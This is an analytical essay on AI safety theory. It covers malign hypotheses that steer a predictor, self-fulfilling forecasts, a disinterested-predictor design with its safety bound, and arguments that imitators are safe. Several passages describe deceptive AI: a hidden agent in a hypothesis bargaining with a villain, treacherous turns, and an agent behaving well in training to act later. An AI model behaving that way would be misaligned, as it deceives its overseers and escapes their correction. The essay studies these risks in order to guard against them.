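In the comments on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth described a case in which a predictor's accuracy lets someone manipulate the people who use it. Dr Nefarious wants to influence people through their predictions of him. For example, he might resolve to poison a reservoir unless the city pays him, expecting the city's predictor to foresee it. The prediction is useful only if it depends on what he will do, but that dependence gives him some control over it, which he can use to manipulate whoever relies on it. Wentworth says the only way to avoid this is not to ask for the prediction, which doesn't help someone who needs it to make a good decision.

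Requiring consensus does not protect against this. Every accurate hypothesis predicts the threat, so the hypotheses agree and the predictor outputs that prediction. Querying a trusted source would produce the same answer.

Wentworth adds a version in which one of the hypotheses contains a malign agent. The agent and a villain in the real world each work out what the other would do and strike a bargain without any contact. The villain produces a very specific string of bits, the agent's hypothesis gains weight by predicting it, and the agent later steers the predictor in the villain's favour. But if a true hypothesis is also under consideration, it predicts the string equally well, so the malign hypothesis gains no weight relative to it. The bargain is therefore dangerous mainly when every hypothesis is wrong about something, as with Ted and Jerry.

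These cases are why Wentworth sees malign hypotheses as an outer alignment problem, since nobody has worked out what the predictor should do about Dr Nefarious. Demski was willing to call the case both an inner and an outer alignment problem. Wentworth replied that the outer part has to be solved anyway, and that only failures of imperfect search would then remain. Demski doubted that solving outer alignment in the intuitive sense would also remove malign agents from a prior.

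In the Dr Nefarious case, Wentworth's diagnosis leads to the more useful remedy. Better hypotheses won't help, so someone has to decide which questions to ask and which answers to release.

Self-fulfilling predictions raise the same difficulty even when no hypothesis is malign. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is low, but a 95 percent chance if the forecast is high enough to start a run. Forecasts of 2 percent and 95 percent would both be correct, so even hypotheses that agree perfectly about how depositors behave don't determine which one to publish. A malign hypothesis could predict 95 percent without losing weight for inaccuracy.

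### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, that tries to deal with such effects explicitly. The predictor is meant to be able to forecast what its own answers would cause without preferring any outcome. It learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Most of the data take the form "this person said that", so that the predictor treats people's claims and goals as evidence to explain rather than something to imitate.

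Separate code decides what to release. When several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the bank, the code chooses among them by explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk. It also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of harm too much compared with staying silent. This could keep Dr Nefarious's threat from reaching its target, but the city would lose the warning, and silence might itself be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that other cases need separate analysis.

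They define having no stake as a kind of symmetry. If two futures are interchangeable under the prior, swapping them shouldn't change how training proceeds or how an ideal predictor answers. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend on the published forecast, in a world where up and down are mirror images. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally toward −5. It could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering.

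The safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\ \le\ C\times R .$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialized predictors are grouped by training loss. $C$ limits how many times larger training can make that share. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, a trained predictor would have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous. The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so its usefulness depends on whether the two numbers are small, and neither can be calculated directly in practice.

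Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard has to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users before a chatbot does severe damage. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, independently, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. They present this calculation as an illustration and don't assume the errors are actually independent. But a single rule, such as "underestimate the risk whenever this condition holds", could produce all 10,000 errors, and multiplying the individual probabilities would then be of very little use. If one error were enough for a catastrophe, the same 1 percent rate would make one predictor in a hundred dangerous. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harms that a single mistaken prediction would be likely to cause, which include many treacherous turns.

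A further assumption matters more for Solomonoff induction. Bengio and colleagues expect that under a broad prior, mechanisms capable of a difficult and harmful plan will take up little of the space of models. Christiano's argument about simulators is a reason to doubt this. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, and the theorem measures danger by that posterior's own estimate of harm. If Christiano is right, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would inherit its malign hypotheses, and more accurate training would make things worse. Bengio and colleagues exclude a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to cause harm, but simulators could exploit a prior that nobody had engineered.

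They also assume that the dataset isn't adversarial and that the guard, working from the exact posterior, would keep the total risk acceptable over the period of use. The second assumption needs checking because many individually acceptable answers could together have a large effect. The paper sets out requirements and leaves a complete design to later work.

### Why an imitator might be safe anyway

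Cohen and Hutter make a simpler case for systems that only imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A system that did both would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas training pushes an advanced imitator toward being indistinguishable from one. For this reason, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts catastrophe needs a very careful argument. They examine six such arguments and reject them all.

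One of the six is that an imitator must be able to plan in order to predict people who plan, and that its planning would lead it to seize power. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a limited and slightly lazy way, so ruthless optimization wouldn't help an imitator predict them. A program can also work out what a planner would do without doing it. For example, it can compute which emails would get a computer factory built without sending any.

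Cohen and Hutter also doubt that an imitator would contain a hidden agent that behaves well in training so that it can act later. Such an agent would need to believe that its choices affect a world that persists after the current calculation ends, and nothing in its task requires that belief. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the agent with that constant. They say that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends partly on the network's architecture. The training pressure to remove the agent could also be very weak, since one deliberate error after a rare history adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

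The basic argument also assumes that the imitation stays good in situations unlike any in the data. Nobody has ever had the power that a very capable AI system might have, so there are no examples of what people would do with it. Some might well try to rule everyone else. This is a stronger objection to the claim that an imitator wouldn't take control than to the claim that it wouldn't let humanity die out.

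Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitation, and they see a serious threat in agents that plan over the long term to earn reward. Developers first train leading language models to imitate and then train them to earn reward, and the case for safe imitation doesn't cover that second stage.
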